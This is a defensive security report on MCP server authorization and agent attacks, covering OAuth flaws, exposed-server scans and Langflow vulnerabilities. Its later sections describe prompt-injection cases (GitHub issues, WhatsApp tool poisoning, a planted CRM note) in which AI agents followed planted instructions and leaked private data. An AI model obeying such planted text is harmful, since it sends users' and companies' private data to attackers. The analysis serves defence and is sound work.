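Suppose the company replaces its ticketing server with one that connects to a commercial helpdesk. The helpdesk's authorization server identifies this tool server as a single client with one fixed ID, however many agents use it. When a worker approves access, the helpdesk therefore records the approval for the tool server, not for the agent that requested access.

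According to Model Context Protocol's security guidance, this becomes dangerous when four conditions hold together:

1. The tool server uses one fixed client ID at the outside service.
2. The tool server lets clients register themselves.
3. The outside service's authorization server remembers the worker's first approval in a browser cookie and skips its consent screen afterward.
4. The tool server doesn't get the worker's consent for each new client before sending the worker to the outside service.

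A stranger's client could then benefit from an approval that the worker gave to a different client. If the stranger gets the worker to open a link that starts a sign-in, the helpdesk recognizes the tool server, finds the earlier approval and skips the approval step. The stranger's client gets access to the helpdesk in the worker's name without anyone stealing a password or a stored token.

Removing any one of the four conditions prevents this. But the tool server's operator can't change how the helpdesk remembers approvals, and may need the fixed ID because the helpdesk offers no other way to register. The specification therefore removes the fourth condition by requiring consent for each client.

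The tool server must show its own consent page before it sends the worker to the helpdesk. The page must name the client, list the access it requests and show the address that will receive the result. The server then stores each worker's decision for each client. A stranger's client has no stored decision, so the worker sees the consent page even when the helpdesk doesn't show one. The server must also wait for the worker's approval before it sets the cookie that lets the sign-in continue, because otherwise an attacker could skip the page.

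This protection still depends on the worker noticing that something is wrong with the request, which is hard if the stranger's client can call itself "Support Agent."

### How clients register

Before an authorization server sends a client a code, it needs a name for the client to show on the consent page and the return address that may receive the code. Having developers register both in advance doesn't scale well in MCP. If 50 kinds of client might each connect to 1,000 servers with separate authorization servers, developers would have to complete 50,000 registrations.

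Dynamic client registration avoided this by letting a client send its own name and return addresses and receive an ID automatically. Zhou and colleagues attribute its popularity to the variety of MCP clients, which include desktop applications, code editors and cloud services. Of the 2,428 OAuth servers they found, 46.0% advertised support for dynamic registration.

But a stranger can register too, and the authorization server often has nothing to check the name they give against. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers and found flaws in how 96.6% of them handled registration.

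The July 2026 revision deprecates dynamic registration in favor of client ID metadata documents, files whose web address serves as the client's ID:

```json
{
  "client_id": "https://agent.example.com/client.json",
  "client_name": "Support Agent",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://agent.example.com/callback"]
}
```

Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires the authorization server to confirm that the `client_id` in a client's metadata file exactly matches the file's address, and to refuse any redirect URI that isn't in the file. A stranger can still publish a file with the name "Support Agent," but only at an address they control. The authorization server can show that address to the worker or accept only approved domains.

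Metadata documents are less effective for programs on a worker's own computer. These programs usually receive the code at `localhost`, an address that refers to the same machine, and another program on that machine may be able to listen there. A malicious program could present the genuine client's metadata document, and the worker would see the genuine name. Under the Model Context Protocol's security requirements, authorization servers must display the hostname of the return address and should add a warning when it is only `localhost`. The warning may not help much, since legitimate desktop programs would trigger it too.

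The method also creates a risk for the authorization server, which now fetches files from addresses that strangers supply. An attacker could make the server send requests to private systems inside the company's network, so it should block internal addresses.

Dynamic registration remains available for older authorization servers. A client that supports every method should use an existing registration if it has one, and otherwise a metadata document. It should use dynamic registration only if the authorization server doesn't support metadata documents. The company in the helpdesk example knows which client its support staff use, so it can register that client in advance and turn off dynamic registration. This would also remove the second condition for the confused deputy attack.

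### Checking which authorization server replied

The July revision also added a client-side check to keep the client from confusing one authorization server with another. The company's client can't make this mistake now because its three internal servers share one authorization server. It could if the company connects the outside translation server from the earlier example, which uses its own.

In a mix-up attack, an attacker who controls one authorization server tries to make the client send that server a code that a different, legitimate authorization server issued. The one-time secret that normally protects a code doesn't help, because the client sends the secret to the attacker's server too.

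To prevent this, the client records its chosen authorization server's identifier, called the issuer, before opening the browser. The reply can include an `iss` value that identifies the server that issued the code. If that value doesn't exactly match the recorded issuer, the client must discard the reply without sending the code anywhere.

The check protects a sign-in only if the authorization server includes `iss` in its reply. When a reply arrives without `iss`, the client rejects it if the server has announced that it sends the value, and otherwise continues without the check. The current Model Context Protocol rules say that authorization servers "should" include `iss`, and a later revision is expected to make it mandatory. A company can get this protection earlier by turning on `iss` in its own authorization server.

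A client must store its registered credentials with the identity of the authorization server that issued them, and must not use them at another one. If a tool server switches to a new authorization server, a client with credentials from an earlier registration should report an error instead of trying the old ones.

### Does the revision move enforcement to developers?

Kale argues that the July revision shifts enforcement from the protocol to endpoints and developers. This argument is strongest for information that a server keeps between calls. Before the revision, session numbers traveled in a header, outside the model's context. The identifiers that now connect calls, such as the number of a draft reply, pass through the model, so a hostile ticket could lead the model to reveal an identifier or use a different one.

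Kale concludes that an identifier planted or read through prompt injection is a valid credential. That is true only if the server breaks the rules and accepts the identifier as proof of identity. Model Context Protocol's guidance is to store the information under the user's verified identity:

```python
def load_draft(token, draft_id):
    return drafts.get(f"{token.subject}:{draft_id}")
```

If a stranger presents a worker's draft number, the server looks for a draft under the stranger's identity and finds nothing. A hostile ticket can still lead the agent to the wrong draft among the worker's own.

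Developers now have to write this line deliberately. But servers that used sessions also had to protect their session numbers from theft, a risk the protocol's guidance covered. The protocol text didn't enforce anything before July either.

Kale's argument is weaker for authorization. Kale's table of changed duties includes checking that a token was meant for the server, but this check has been mandatory since the June 2025 revision. Tabata describes the six authorization changes in the July revision as clarifications of established OAuth practice, with no fundamentally new concepts. Much of the new work also falls on people who don't build tool servers. Client developers must check the issuer, and operators of authorization servers must fetch and validate metadata documents.

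Software libraries can take over much of this. Kale reports that all four of the protocol's main development kits supported the new version by the end of its first day. A library can check a token's issuer or audience because the rule is the same everywhere. A rule that worker 117 may see only customers in the north is specific to one company, so enforcing it remains the job of the people who build the server, as it was before July.

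### Letting the company approve for everyone

In the standard flow, each employee approves each connection. *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows* (Parecki, 2025) proposed moving this decision to the company's identity provider, the service employees use to sign in to their work accounts. The proposal became an optional extension to the protocol, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which the maintainers declared stable in June 2026.

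The worker signs in to the host once through the identity provider. When the agent needs the customer-records server, the client sends the identity provider a request for an identity assertion, a signed statement that identifies the worker. The identity provider first checks the company's policy, for example whether the worker belongs to the support group. If the policy allows access, the client exchanges the assertion for an ordinary access token at the tool server's authorization server.

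The tool server's authorization server now relies on another party's decision, so it has to check the assertion. Anthropic's instructions for server builders include checking who issued the assertion, which authorization server and client it is for, whether it has expired, and whether anyone has used it before.

A vendor that serves many companies also has to keep their users apart at this step. Anthropic tells vendors to link each customer's workspace to one trusted issuer and compare the issuer's full address. For assertions that Claude issues, the issuer addresses for different customers differ only in the last part, so a vendor that compares only the domain would admit other customers' users. An email address isn't enough, because anyone who runs an identity provider can put any email address in an assertion. The vendor should accept an email address only if it has verified the user's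 email or the customer has verified the domain.

Central control makes it much easier to remove access because, when a support worker leaves, the company can cut off access to all the servers in one place. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes this as immediate, which is true only of new tokens. According to Anthropic's instructions, access tokens already issued stay valid until they expire, so a removed user with a one-hour token can keep access for up to an hour.

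This is still much better than a 90-day refresh token that someone forgets to revoke. Claude doesn't use refresh tokens in this flow. Whenever it needs a new access token, it gets a new assertion without asking the worker, so a short token lifetime doesn't make the worker sign in more often.

The extension also helps keep work and personal accounts separate. The Model Context Protocol announcement notes that in the standard flow, a user can connect a personal account to a work tool. The extension has no account-selection step, so this is much harder to do by mistake.

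Under the extension, workers lose the chance to refuse a connection. A support worker who only answers billing questions might have declined access to the code repository, but the worker's agent may be connected to that server at first login because everyone in the support group is allowed to use it. If the host also registers every tool automatically, the agent receives all 40 tools, even though neither the worker nor the administrator has considered whether it needs them. A person's group membership usually grants more access than an agent needs for one task.

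A mistake by a central administrator also affects more people than a mistake by one user. If the administrator adds the wrong group to the customer-records server, everyone in that group gets access at once. If each person had to approve the connection individually, some of them would probably never have connected.

For the example company's three servers, central approval seems clearly better than individual approval. The protocol's maintainers call individual approval ideal for consumer applications, where people decide what happens to their own data. But a company's customer records belong to the company or its customers, and a support worker has no special authority to share them. Workers who face a consent screen for every server are also likely to approve without reading.

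Employees have a real interest in whether a server can read their own email or calendar, so it makes sense for the company to set the maximum access and let them switch on the connections they need within that limit. The company can still revoke access centrally, and each employee only has to click a few times.

Company-wide approval isn't available everywhere yet. Okta was the only supported identity provider at launch, and each client and server has to add support for the extension. Anthropic also offers a beta version in which Claude issues the assertion instead of the company's identity provider. This assertion confirms that the worker belongs to the company's Claude organization but includes no information about groups, so a vendor would have to use its own records to distinguish a support worker from an engineer.

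## How often remote servers check who is calling

The regional limit in the customer lookup works only if a verified token identifies the worker. A server that accepts calls without a credential cannot check who is calling, so anyone who can reach its address can use its tools. The protocol allows this because authorization is optional. Two groups of scans in 2026 measured how common such servers are on the public internet.

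### Servers that require no credential

Zhou and colleagues at Fudan University searched for signs of MCP in FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index services connected to the internet, and found 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each one the handshake that opened an MCP session at the time, and 7,973 gave a valid reply. They checked a random sample of 100 of these by hand, and all but one were real tool servers.

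| What the server requires | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No credential | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

About 60% of the servers check callers in some way, but almost half of those check only a static token or key. Such a server can distinguish between workers if each has a separate key, but if the whole support desk shares one, the server can verify only that the caller has the key.

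The study counts network addresses, so a company or service with several addresses is counted more than once. Zhou and colleagues looked more closely at 1,118 of the OAuth servers and excluded 387 (about 35%) as duplicates, such as several copies of one service. The share of distinct services that are open could be higher or lower than 40.55%, depending on how many duplicates the other two groups contain. Another 32 of the 1,118 advertised OAuth but required no authentication, so a few servers in the OAuth row are open too.

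Leaving a server open can be reasonable, for example if it searches public documentation. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. They don't give the sample size, so their finding can't be used to estimate what share of open servers expose something important.

### A customer database open to anyone

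One server in that selection was connected to a company's customer-management system. The company intended the server for internal use but left out authentication, so anyone who could connect could query more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. Zhou and colleagues reported the problem to the company, and it is now listed in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-61510.

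This is the closest real counterpart to the example company's customer-records server. An outsider could have read the records without a stolen token, a hostile ticket or even a model, because the server was reachable from the internet and accepted calls without a credential. Fixing either fault would have kept outsiders away. Developers of internal servers may skip authentication because they expect the company's firewall to block outsiders, but then a single mistake in the network settings opens the server to anyone on the internet.

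### Mistakes in servers that use OAuth

Requiring OAuth doesn't guarantee that a server implements it safely. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of the OAuth servers by watching sign-ins and, where necessary, sending altered requests to see whether the server accepted them. Their software flagged 379 possible flaws, and manual checks confirmed 325, including at least one on every server.

| Category (share of servers affected) | Flaw | Servers | Share |
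|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic registration (96.6%) | Lets a stranger register any return address | 114 | 95.8% |
| | Accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 | 10.1% |
| Clients on users' machines (85.7%) | Accepts sign-ins without the one-time secret, or with a weak form of it | 81 | 68.1% |
| | Doesn't show the return address on the consent page | 72 | 60.5% |
| Ordinary OAuth mistakes (28.6%) | Doesn't check the return address strictly | 28 | 23.5% |
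| | Accepts a sign-in code more than once | 6 | 5.0% |
| | Doesn't properly tie the reply to the request | 3 | 2.5% |
| Sign-in to a second service (15.1%) | Requires the one-time secret from the agent but doesn't use one with the second service | 12 | 10.1% |
| | Accepts a return address that someone changed during the sign-in | 7 | 5.9% |

The nine counts add up to 335, not the reported total of 325, though the difference is too small to affect the conclusions.

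The most common flaw is partly a design choice. Dynamic registration is meant to admit unfamiliar clients, and some of those are web services with their own return addresses. The flaw is still dangerous because a worker who approves a stranger's client sends the stranger the sign-in code. Nine vulnerabilities from the study entered the public catalog, and seven of them were of this kind.

The 96.6% figure is also limited to servers with dynamic registration, because Zhou and colleagues' method needed clients that could register themselves. It doesn't cover the 1,310 OAuth servers that didn't advertise this feature. A company can stop strangers from registering their own return addresses by registering its support agent in advance and turning off dynamic registration, but its authorization server must still reject unregistered client IDs.

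Failing to require the one-time secret is harder to excuse. MCP clients have to use it, but 81 servers also accepted sign-ins without it or with a weak form. Server operators can fix this by refusing such sign-ins, without waiting for any client to change.

Most of these flaws are much less serious than having no authentication, because an attacker typically has to intercept a code or get a worker to open a link and approve a request. Flawed OAuth servers are also common outside MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study, OAuch, in which 97 of 100 ordinary OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. OAuch also found that 43% of the providers that supported the one-time secret could be made to skip or weaken it. MCP servers look worse on this point, though the two studies chose their samples differently.

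### What open servers offer a stranger

The harm a stranger can do depends on the server's tools. For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026), an independent researcher, collected server addresses from 11 sources, including certificate records, software libraries and MCP directories. Four scans between 15 and 24 July 2026 confirmed 640 different servers, and Padilla then ran automated security tests on 414 of them.

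Across the 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that were advertised as able to run operating-system commands and required no authentication. Such a tool lets a caller do almost anything the server's account can do, which may include reading the passwords the server uses for other services. On the example company's customer-records server, a caller could use one such tool to bypass nearly all the limits on the other 12 tools.

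The figure of 687 counts tools, and one server can list many, so a count of servers is more useful. Padilla rated 41 of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July (8.8%) as critical, which Padilla equates with unauthenticated command execution. Even this count may somewhat overstate the danger, because Padilla identified these tools largely from their names and descriptions, which can't show whether commands run in an isolated environment with nothing valuable in it.

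The automated tests also flagged 38 of the 414 servers because a tool appeared to pass a caller's text into a command or database query without checking it. They flagged 29 because a caller could apparently make the server send requests to addresses the caller chose, potentially including private ones inside the server's network. Padilla hasn't yet measured how accurate these tests are and advises treating the counts as estimates. Manual checks confirmed 68 vulnerabilities in total, 19 of which were public when Padilla wrote the paper.

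The tests also flagged 47 servers for tool poisoning, whereas Kraishan's census of registered servers found none. Padilla's category is broader and includes, for example, tool lists that change during a session without notice, while the census searched source code for suspicious wording. Without an accuracy figure for the tests, the 47 cases aren't good evidence that one live server in nine is malicious.

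Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) no longer responded as MCP servers three days later. Some had probably shut down permanently, but others may have been running on a sleeping laptop or a hosting service that was restarting. Only 9 of the 41 critical servers (22%) had stopped responding, compared with 43.5% of the rest, so the high overall turnover is not very reassuring.

Padilla takes the turnover as a sign that developers deploy servers without a security review. That is plausible, but an outside scan can't show whether anyone reviewed a server. Because of the turnover, a company's inventory of its own servers can go out of date within days.

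### Why the figures disagree

Published figures for exposed servers range from about 7% to more than 90%, mainly because they measure different things.

| What the figure measures | Source | Servers examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live servers that require no credential | Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 | 40.55% |
| Live servers that require no credential to call a tool | Padilla, 21 July scan | 464 | 22.8% |
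| Registered servers whose code allows network access without authentication | Kraishan, corrected for false alarms | 14,353 | 6.83% |
| Live servers that don't use OAuth | Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 | 69.55% |
| Live servers that don't use OAuth | Padilla, tested servers | 414 | 91.8% |

Padilla's 91.8% includes servers that require a static token or an API key, so it isn't the share that anyone can use. Padilla blurs this distinction in one passage by calling the figure a rate of "unauthenticated servers". The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%, which combines servers with no authentication and those with static credentials.

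The remaining gap probably comes from how Padilla selected servers. Padilla counted a server as confirmed only if it completed the opening handshake, and didn't test servers that replied with an authentication error. A properly protected OAuth server refuses a first request without a token, so this selection excluded many of the servers that use OAuth as intended. If it excluded about 80% of OAuth servers and none of the others, the 69.55% in the Fudan data would become roughly 91.8%.

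The same selection should also have raised Padilla's share of servers that require no credential, but it is only 22.8%, well below the Fudan figure. One possible reason is that some servers show their tool list to anyone but require a credential to use the tools. Padilla's figure excludes these servers, while the Fudan figure may include them because Zhou and colleagues avoided calling sensitive tools on a large scale. The sources and dates also differ. Between a fifth and two-fifths of the live servers that such scans find seem to let anyone in.

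Kraishan's 6.83% is a share of all registered servers, many of which run only on a user's own machine and don't accept calls from the network. If about one registered server in six were remote, 6.83% of all of them would equal about 40% of the remote ones, close to the Fudan result. The figure also comes from source code, which doesn't show how a server was deployed. A company may put a server without authentication behind a gateway that requires it, or turn off the authentication that a server's code provides.

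A company choosing a public server can check directly whether that server requires a credential, so these averages don't help much with the choice. They are more useful as a warning against assuming that a server requires one.

### A sign-in that admitted everyone

A server that requires a token is still open to everyone if it issues tokens to anyone who asks. Langflow, an open-source tool for building agents and workflows, did this by default. A Langflow installation can also be a tool server, because it can offer its workflows to other agents as MCP tools.

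IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (July 2026) disclosed that anyone who could reach a Langflow server over the network could get an administrator's bearer token valid for 365 days. The cause was a setting called automatic login, which signs users in as administrators without a password. IBM rated the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity and released a fix.

*MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) reports that Langflow still gave administrator sessions to anonymous callers after earlier fixes shortened the life of the tokens. Shorter lifetimes provide little protection when an attacker can request another token.

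IBM published a new Langflow bulletin on 28 October. It covers every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 and describes one critical flaw as an incomplete fix to the automatic login control, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026). A second critical flaw could let a caller without an account run code on the server through the MCP function that lists tools. Both are rated 9.8, the same as the July flaw.

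Only version 1.13.0 fixes the flaws, and it turns automatic login off by default. The developers released version 1.12.8 on the same day, 22 October, with the flaws still in it, so a company that installed the latest update in the older series remained exposed. IBM offers no workaround and doesn't state in its bulletin whether servers with automatic login turned off are vulnerable, so turning it off is a sensible precaution but not a substitute for upgrading.

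Neither critical flaw was in the US government's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities on 30 October, though six other Langflow flaws were. Trent adds that nobody had publicly confirmed an attack by early November. This is only mildly reassuring, because an intruder with a genuine administrator session may be hard to tell from an administrator in the logs.

A related flaw appeared in the part of Langflow that controls access to each project's tools. IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal, authorization* explains that a list of settings requiring an API key omitted the default, "none," so in some configurations Langflow treated callers without a credential as the system's administrator. This too was an incomplete fix of an earlier problem.

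In both cases, Langflow gave full access to callers it couldn't identify. A safer server refuses them:

```python
def identify_caller(request):
    token = read_bearer_token(request)
    if token is None:
        raise Unauthorized()
    return verify(token)
```

With this code, a forgotten setting locks out legitimate users, who will complain. With Langflow's approach, it lets strangers in, and probably nobody notices.

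The Hacker News notes that Langflow's code included a warning that automatic login "bypasses authentication and should only be used in development environments." But the setting was on by default, and many people never read the code of software they install. Padilla argues that MCP as a whole has the same problem. Its designers first had local servers in mind, where the operating system keeps outsiders away, and the easiest way to set up a network server still omits authentication. Padilla recommends that development kits turn OAuth on by default for network servers, so that developers have to switch it off deliberately.

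That seems right for any server that holds company data, even though it slows the first test of a new server. Changing an unsafe default later is more disruptive. Langflow users who relied on automatic login have to set up an account with a password before upgrading, or they may lock themselves out.

### Servers inside company networks

The example company's three servers wouldn't appear in any of these scans if its network were set up properly. FOFA and Shodan can't reach servers behind a firewall, and Padilla's scans covered only servers that answered from the internet, so neither study can show how many internal servers require a credential.

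The bias could go either way. Large companies usually have a central sign-in system that a new tool server can use, which makes authentication easier to add. But developers often take less care with systems they believe outsiders can't reach. GitGuardian found that internal code repositories contain secrets far more often than public ones, which suggests that developers could be less careful with internal tool servers too.

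The Fudan tests also left out the servers most like a company's own. Zhou and colleagues excluded 316 OAuth servers, more than twice as many as they tested, because strict enterprise access controls prevented them from completing a sign-in. If none of the 316 had a flaw, the share of flawed servers in the combined group would fall from 100% to 27%. But such controls mainly keep outsiders from getting an account. They don't necessarily prevent flaws that attackers exploit by misleading an employee who already has an account, so the true share could still be high.

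An internal server without authentication is safer than one exposed to the internet, but it relies on everything else inside the network being trustworthy. Malware on an employee's laptop, a curious colleague, or an agent with a tool for fetching web addresses could query it. Outside websites may also be able to reach it through an employee's browser. According to IBM's July bulletin, Langflow accepted requests from other websites so permissively that any site a user visited might have been able to collect a token. A firewall wouldn't necessarily have prevented this, because an employee's browser can reach internal servers.

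A company can measure its own exposure more reliably than any outside scan can. Trent recommends listing every tool server named in agents' configuration files, looking for other MCP programs that accept network connections, and fixing any server that lists its tools without requiring a credential. Servers that listen on all of a machine's network addresses deserve particular attention if only programs on that machine need them.

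Testing the tool list isn't enough, because a server may protect the list but not every tool. The example company could call each of its 40 tools with no token, with an expired token and with a token meant for a different server. All 120 calls should fail, and a program could repeat them after every release. The company should run them on a copy with invented data, because one tool deletes tickets, and a missing check would let that call succeed.

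## Harm done through access that was properly granted

A company can fix every fault described so far and still lose data. Suppose the example company's three servers refuse all 120 test calls, every token has the right audience, and the customer lookup respects the worker's region. An outsider then plants instructions in a ticket. The support agent follows them by looking up another customer in the worker's region and posting that customer's details in its reply to the outsider. Every check passes because the agent is allowed to look up that customer and to post replies.

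The checks compare each call with the caller's rights but not with the task. The worker asked for an answer about a double charge, and the token contains no record of that request. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, likewise says that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without authorizing everything the agent might do there.

### Three abilities that combine

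*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three abilities that together allow this kind of theft: the agent can read private data, it reads text that an attacker can write, and it can send information out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, because the attacker needs data worth stealing, a way to instruct the agent, and a way to get the data out.

The support agent has all three abilities even with only the four tools it needs, because it reads outsiders' text in tickets, looks up private customer records, and sends replies to outsiders.

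The ability to send data out is the easiest to overlook. Willison points out that a tool can leak data by requesting a web address, loading an image or offering a link for the user to click. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes a case involving a Slack tool server that Anthropic published but no longer maintains. If an agent posted a message containing a link, even in a private channel, fetching a preview of the link could send data to an outside server.

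Outsiders' text can also turn up in places that look internal. Reco, a security vendor, planted instructions in a note on a customer record and gave the record to Claude Fable 5. The system prompt told the model to treat such notes only as data, but the model followed the instructions and looked up an unrelated company's deal. One vendor's test can't show how often this happens, but it does show that customer records aren't automatically safe for an agent to read. The NSA warns of a similar problem when one agent's output becomes another's input. If the support agent copies part of a hostile ticket into a customer record, an agent that never reads tickets may follow the ticket's instructions weeks later.

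Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned Willison's observation into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should be able to do at most two of three things in one session: process untrustworthy input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate externally. Willison's version covers theft, while Meta's also covers damage such as deleting tickets, because its third item includes making changes. An agent that needs all three abilities should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

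The rule gives the example company three options:

| Property removed | What the support agent would do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Handle tickets only from trusted senders | Can't serve the public |
| Private data | Answer from public help pages | Can't explain a double charge |
| Changes and outside communication | Draft replies for a worker to approve | A worker has to read every draft |

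Only the third is realistic for this support desk. It still depends on the worker noticing another customer's address in a draft, and Meta acknowledges that people may confirm warnings blindly. OpenAI adds that approving the outgoing message doesn't undo the agent's reading of sensitive records or stop a leak through another permitted route.

### The GitHub case

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) demonstrated the full combination with a single tool server. The researchers set up a GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone on GitHub can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers filed one containing planted instructions, then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the repository's open issues.

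The agent read the planted text, fetched information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository. Anyone could then read the names of private projects and the fictional user's salary and plan to move to South America.

The tool descriptions contained no malicious instructions, and the server worked as designed. Claude Desktop asks for approval of each call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop monitoring the calls. It concludes that GitHub couldn't fix the problem with a server patch alone, because the same failure can occur in any agent that reads public issues and has access to private code.

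Broad access made the leak possible. The NSA explains that the user gives GitHub's tools blanket permission to act on the user's behalf, which can cover every repository, public or private. A token limited to the Pac-Man repository would have left the agent with nothing private to disclose. The tools in Invariant Labs' demonstration were genuine, although the NSA blames "malicious or compromised tools" for the exposure. Carefully vetting the GitHub server would therefore not have protected a company from this leak.

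GitHub has since added several protections. One, introduced in August 2025, scans tool calls involving public repositories for passwords, keys and other secrets and blocks those that contain any, though the user can override the block (GitHub, 2025). GitHub says this doesn't stop leaks of other data. Such a scanner doesn't recognize project names, moving plans or a salary as secrets.

In December, GitHub (2025) started removing invisible characters and other hidden text from issues and pull requests before they reach the model. This helps against instructions hidden from human readers, but not against visible ones. GitHub also introduced an optional lockdown mode, which keeps the agent from seeing public-repository content written by people who don't have permission to change the code. That comes closer to solving the problem because it removes one of the three abilities. However, an agent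 in lockdown mode can't help with bug reports from strangers, which are a large part of what public issues are for.

In January 2026, GitHub added automatic filtering that matches the tool list to the token's permissions (GitHub, 2026). This shortens the agent's list if the token is narrow, but changes it little if the token is broad.

Lockdown mode itself later turned out to be flawed. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529*, a server shared by several users stored the first user's access information and reused it for the others. It could therefore treat an untrusted author's text as safe and let planted instructions through. The protection against prompt injection depended on keeping users' data separate, the same kind of check that failed at Asana.

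### The WhatsApp case

In the GitHub case, one server supplied all three abilities, but they can also come from different servers. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes the demonstration that the NSA later cited, in which a malicious server changed its tool description after installation.

In one attack, a malicious tool server offered a tool that supplied a daily fact. The agent didn't need to call the tool, because its description was enough to change how the agent used a trusted WhatsApp server. When the user sent a message, the agent sent the user's chat history to the attacker's number instead. It did this with the WhatsApp server's sending tool, using access that the user had properly granted. Running the malicious server in an isolated environment wouldn't have helped, because the harm came from the text it gave the model.

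The user had to approve the message, but the approval dialog initially showed only an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a short greeting. The chat history was in the same message, hidden unless the user scrolled to the right.

Two days later, Invariant Labs added an experiment that required no malicious server. The researchers sent the user a WhatsApp message containing planted instructions. When the agent listed recent chats, it read the message and leaked information about the user's contacts. This attack required much less access than the first, since the attacker needed only the user's phone number, but it was somewhat harder to achieve. The researchers suggest that models may give less weight to tool results than to tool descriptions, partly because of how developers train them.

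This second experiment more closely resembles a support desk, which has to accept messages from strangers. Protection against a changed description, as in the first experiment, still depends on the host.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

Both cases were demonstrations by researchers. The NSA lists them among "real-world MCP security issues," but it uses that heading for identified risks as well as exploited ones. After Invariant Labs' announcement, Maple wrote in *The Dark Side of "Just Hooking Up" AI Agents to GitHub* that there was no known active attack of this kind.

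By June 2025, Willison had collected dozens of demonstrated attacks on widely used products from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and others. The vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. This works when one vendor controls the whole product, but it doesn't protect a company that combines tools from several vendors, because each vendor sees only its own part.

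Criminals have also targeted MCP users. UpGuard describes a February 2026 case in which an established malware operation called SmartLoader copied a tool server for the Oura smart ring and added malicious code. The group spent three months building fake developer accounts to make the copy look trustworthy, then submitted it to a legitimate marketplace. Because this attack used malicious code in the server itself, it isn't evidence of attacks through planted text in tool results.

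The instruction file that Forever Security found on a customer's computer in October 2026 is better evidence that people outside research laboratories plant text for agents. The file arrived as a download, not as a tool result. Microsoft has also reported attacks on company agents, without identifying any victims. These cases make the threat credible, but a company can't use them to estimate how likely it is to face such an attack.

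### Risks that arise only between tools

In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for dangerous combinations among 90,200 tools from 10,121 public tool servers, which they had collected between April and July 2025.

Their program, SCAN-MCP, first matches each tool to the code that runs it. A language model then identifies each tool's inputs and sensitive operations. For every ordered pair of tools on a server, the model also judges whether the first tool's output or effects could help the second do something harmful. Fixed rules keep only chains of at most four tools that start with untrusted input and end with a risky operation. Finally, the model drafts a test for each remaining chain and for each flaw it found in a single tool.

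Zha and colleagues ran these tests by hand on a sample of 100 servers, using isolated virtual machines:

| | All 10,121 servers | Sample of 100 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Reported problems | 27,123 | 150 |
| Problems involving a chain of tools | 8,422 (31%) | 20 (13%) |
| Confirmed by a test | Not tested | 124, including 19 chains |

The 19 confirmed chains came from nine servers. For each one, the researchers also ran the last tool alone from the same starting state, and the harmful effect never occurred, which is good evidence that the harm came from the combination of tools. Three other scanners, which examined tools one at a time, reported no chains.

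One confirmed chain involved a server for controlling a web browser, with separate tools for opening a page, clicking and uploading a file, all normal browser actions. Together, these tools could send a private file from the user's machine to an attacker's website. The vendor first considered the report out of scope, then changed how the server handled file uploads about two weeks later.

The total of 8,422 is much less certain than the 19 confirmed in the sample. If the sample's 20 chain reports were a random selection from the full set, the 95% confidence interval for the share that could be confirmed would be about 76% to 99%. But the sample doesn't look typical. It had 0.20 chain reports per server, compared with 0.83 in the full collection. Servers with at least 50 tools account for 31% of chain reports in the full collection but none in the sample. Even without reports from those servers,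 the full collection has almost 0.6 per server. Zha and colleagues describe the full count as a sign of risk rather than an estimate of how common these vulnerabilities are.

The program also misses some chains. With several filters turned off, it raised many more false alarms but found eight more chains that the researchers confirmed. The complete version therefore found 19 of at least 27 real chains in the sample, or at most about 70%.

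For companies, the largest omission is that SCAN-MCP examines one server at a time. Of the example company's 780 pairs of tools, 531 (68%) consist of tools on different servers. The WhatsApp attack with a malicious server depended on a connection between tools on different servers. Zha and colleagues cite two earlier studies, *Les Dissonances* and *Mind Your Server*, which examined how one tool can collect or corrupt another's data and how combinations of tools can disclose private information.

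All these tests assume that someone can get the tools to run in the harmful order. They show what an agent could do if it followed hostile instructions, but they don't measure how likely it is to follow them.

### Where the 78.3% figure comes from

Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, repeats a widely cited statistic that connecting five tool servers to one agent produced a 78.3% attack success rate in tests by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The article links to a guide to the OWASP list by Cycode, another security company, which also credits Unit 42.

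The figure appears in a January 2026 paper by other researchers, *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), which also describes the experiment. Maloyan and Namiot tested attacks on agents connected to as many as five servers: four ordinary ones for files, code, a database and Slack, and one they had built for attacks. They used three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Their paper cites a Unit 42 report on a different point, which may be how the credit got mixed up.

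| Servers connected, one of them hostile | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 47.8% | 58.4% | 67.1% | 78.3% |
| Attacks that spread to other servers' operations | Not applicable | 34.2% | 51.8% | 72.4% |

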